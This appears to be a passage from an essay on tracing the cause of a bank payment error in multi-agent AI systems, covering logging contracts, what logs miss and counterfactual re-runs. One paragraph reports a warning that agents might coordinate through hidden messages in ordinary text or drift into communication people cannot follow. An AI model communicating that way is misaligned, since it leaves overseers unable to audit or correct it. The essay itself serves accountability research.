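The bank has the most power to prevent this dispute before it sends the tracing firm any work. Their contract could require the firm to name its subcontractors, keep logs for a fixed period and give an independent investigator access after a serious loss. The bank and the firm could each keep a copy of every message between their agents, so that neither could alter the record alone. On the open internet, where the bank can't negotiate such terms, it could limit its agents to actions it can reverse.

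Reid and colleagues point out that some of the necessary controls depend on shared infrastructure that a single firm can't build, such as standards for agent identity. They aim to show policymakers which risks no existing party can control.

### What a complete log leaves out

Even a bank with every message and tool call from every firm might not find the cause, because the cause may lie outside the agents' actions. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice. The company's current policy sends invoices of $25,000 or more to procurement, but the agent's instruction file still has the old $50,000 threshold, so the agent follows its instructions and sends the invoice down the ordinary payment route. Later steps then go ahead despite two warnings, that the invoice needs a procurement review and that approval is still pending.

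An investigator looking for the earliest faulty step would probably blame the agent that chose the route, although it followed its instructions. The fault began when someone changed the policy without updating the instruction file, perhaps months before the log starts. To find that person, the company needs the history of its instruction files, including who was supposed to maintain them.

Logs are also poor evidence of omissions. When the bank refunded one £20 fee and missed eleven others, no agent had the job of checking the whole year, so the log contains no failed check. An investigator would notice the gap only by comparing the log with a list of what should have happened.

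Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might coordinate through hidden messages inside ordinary text, or that their communication might drift into a form people can't follow. In either case, the bank could store every message and still not know what its agents had told one another.

Finally, a claim about a cause depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a log doesn't record. The experts who labelled Who&When judged this themselves, and Liao and colleagues ask a model to judge it. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the cause by a stricter test, which reruns the system from the corrected step.

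### Re-running the failure

The bank could apply that test in a copy of its system where payments aren't real. It would need to have saved the model versions, prompts, files and tool results from the original run. Because agents can act differently each time, it would repeat each version many times and compare how often they failed:

$$\text{effect of step } t = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{original step}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{corrected step})$$

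Suppose the Evans case fails in 90% of re-runs with the original steps, 10% when the case handler opens the right file, and 5% when the payment reviewer compares the account numbers. The first correction lowers the failure rate by 80 percentage points and the second by 85. With 100 re-runs of each version, each estimate would be accurate to within about 8 points, so the bank couldn't say which step mattered more. The two effects also add up to more than 100 points, so the bank can't treat them as shares of the blame, but they do show that it could have prevented the error at either step.

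Re-runs would test automated fault-finding better than the existing labels do. The bank could take 200 natural failures, measure the effect of each suspicious step, and see whether the software picks a step whose correction prevents the failure. It would then fix the faults the software identified and count failures on new complaints. Luo and colleagues say that nobody has yet checked whether their method leads to successful repairs.

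The same experiment could test structured handovers fairly if all versions used identical instructions and answer formats and differed only in the information that agents pass to one another. In another version, a separate team would run half the chain and share only signed reports. If investigators found the right step much less often in that version, the bank would know it needs access to the other firm's logs.

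The bank can test whether its records are good enough for people to decide who should answer for the payment, which re-runs can't establish. It could give the same case to several auditors who had no part in the work and ask each to name the person who could have prevented the loss. Some would receive only the agents' logs, while others would also see who approved the launch, who maintained the instructions and what each of them knew about clients with the same surname. If the auditors agreed only when they had the additional records, the bank would need to keep those records as carefully as it keeps the logs.
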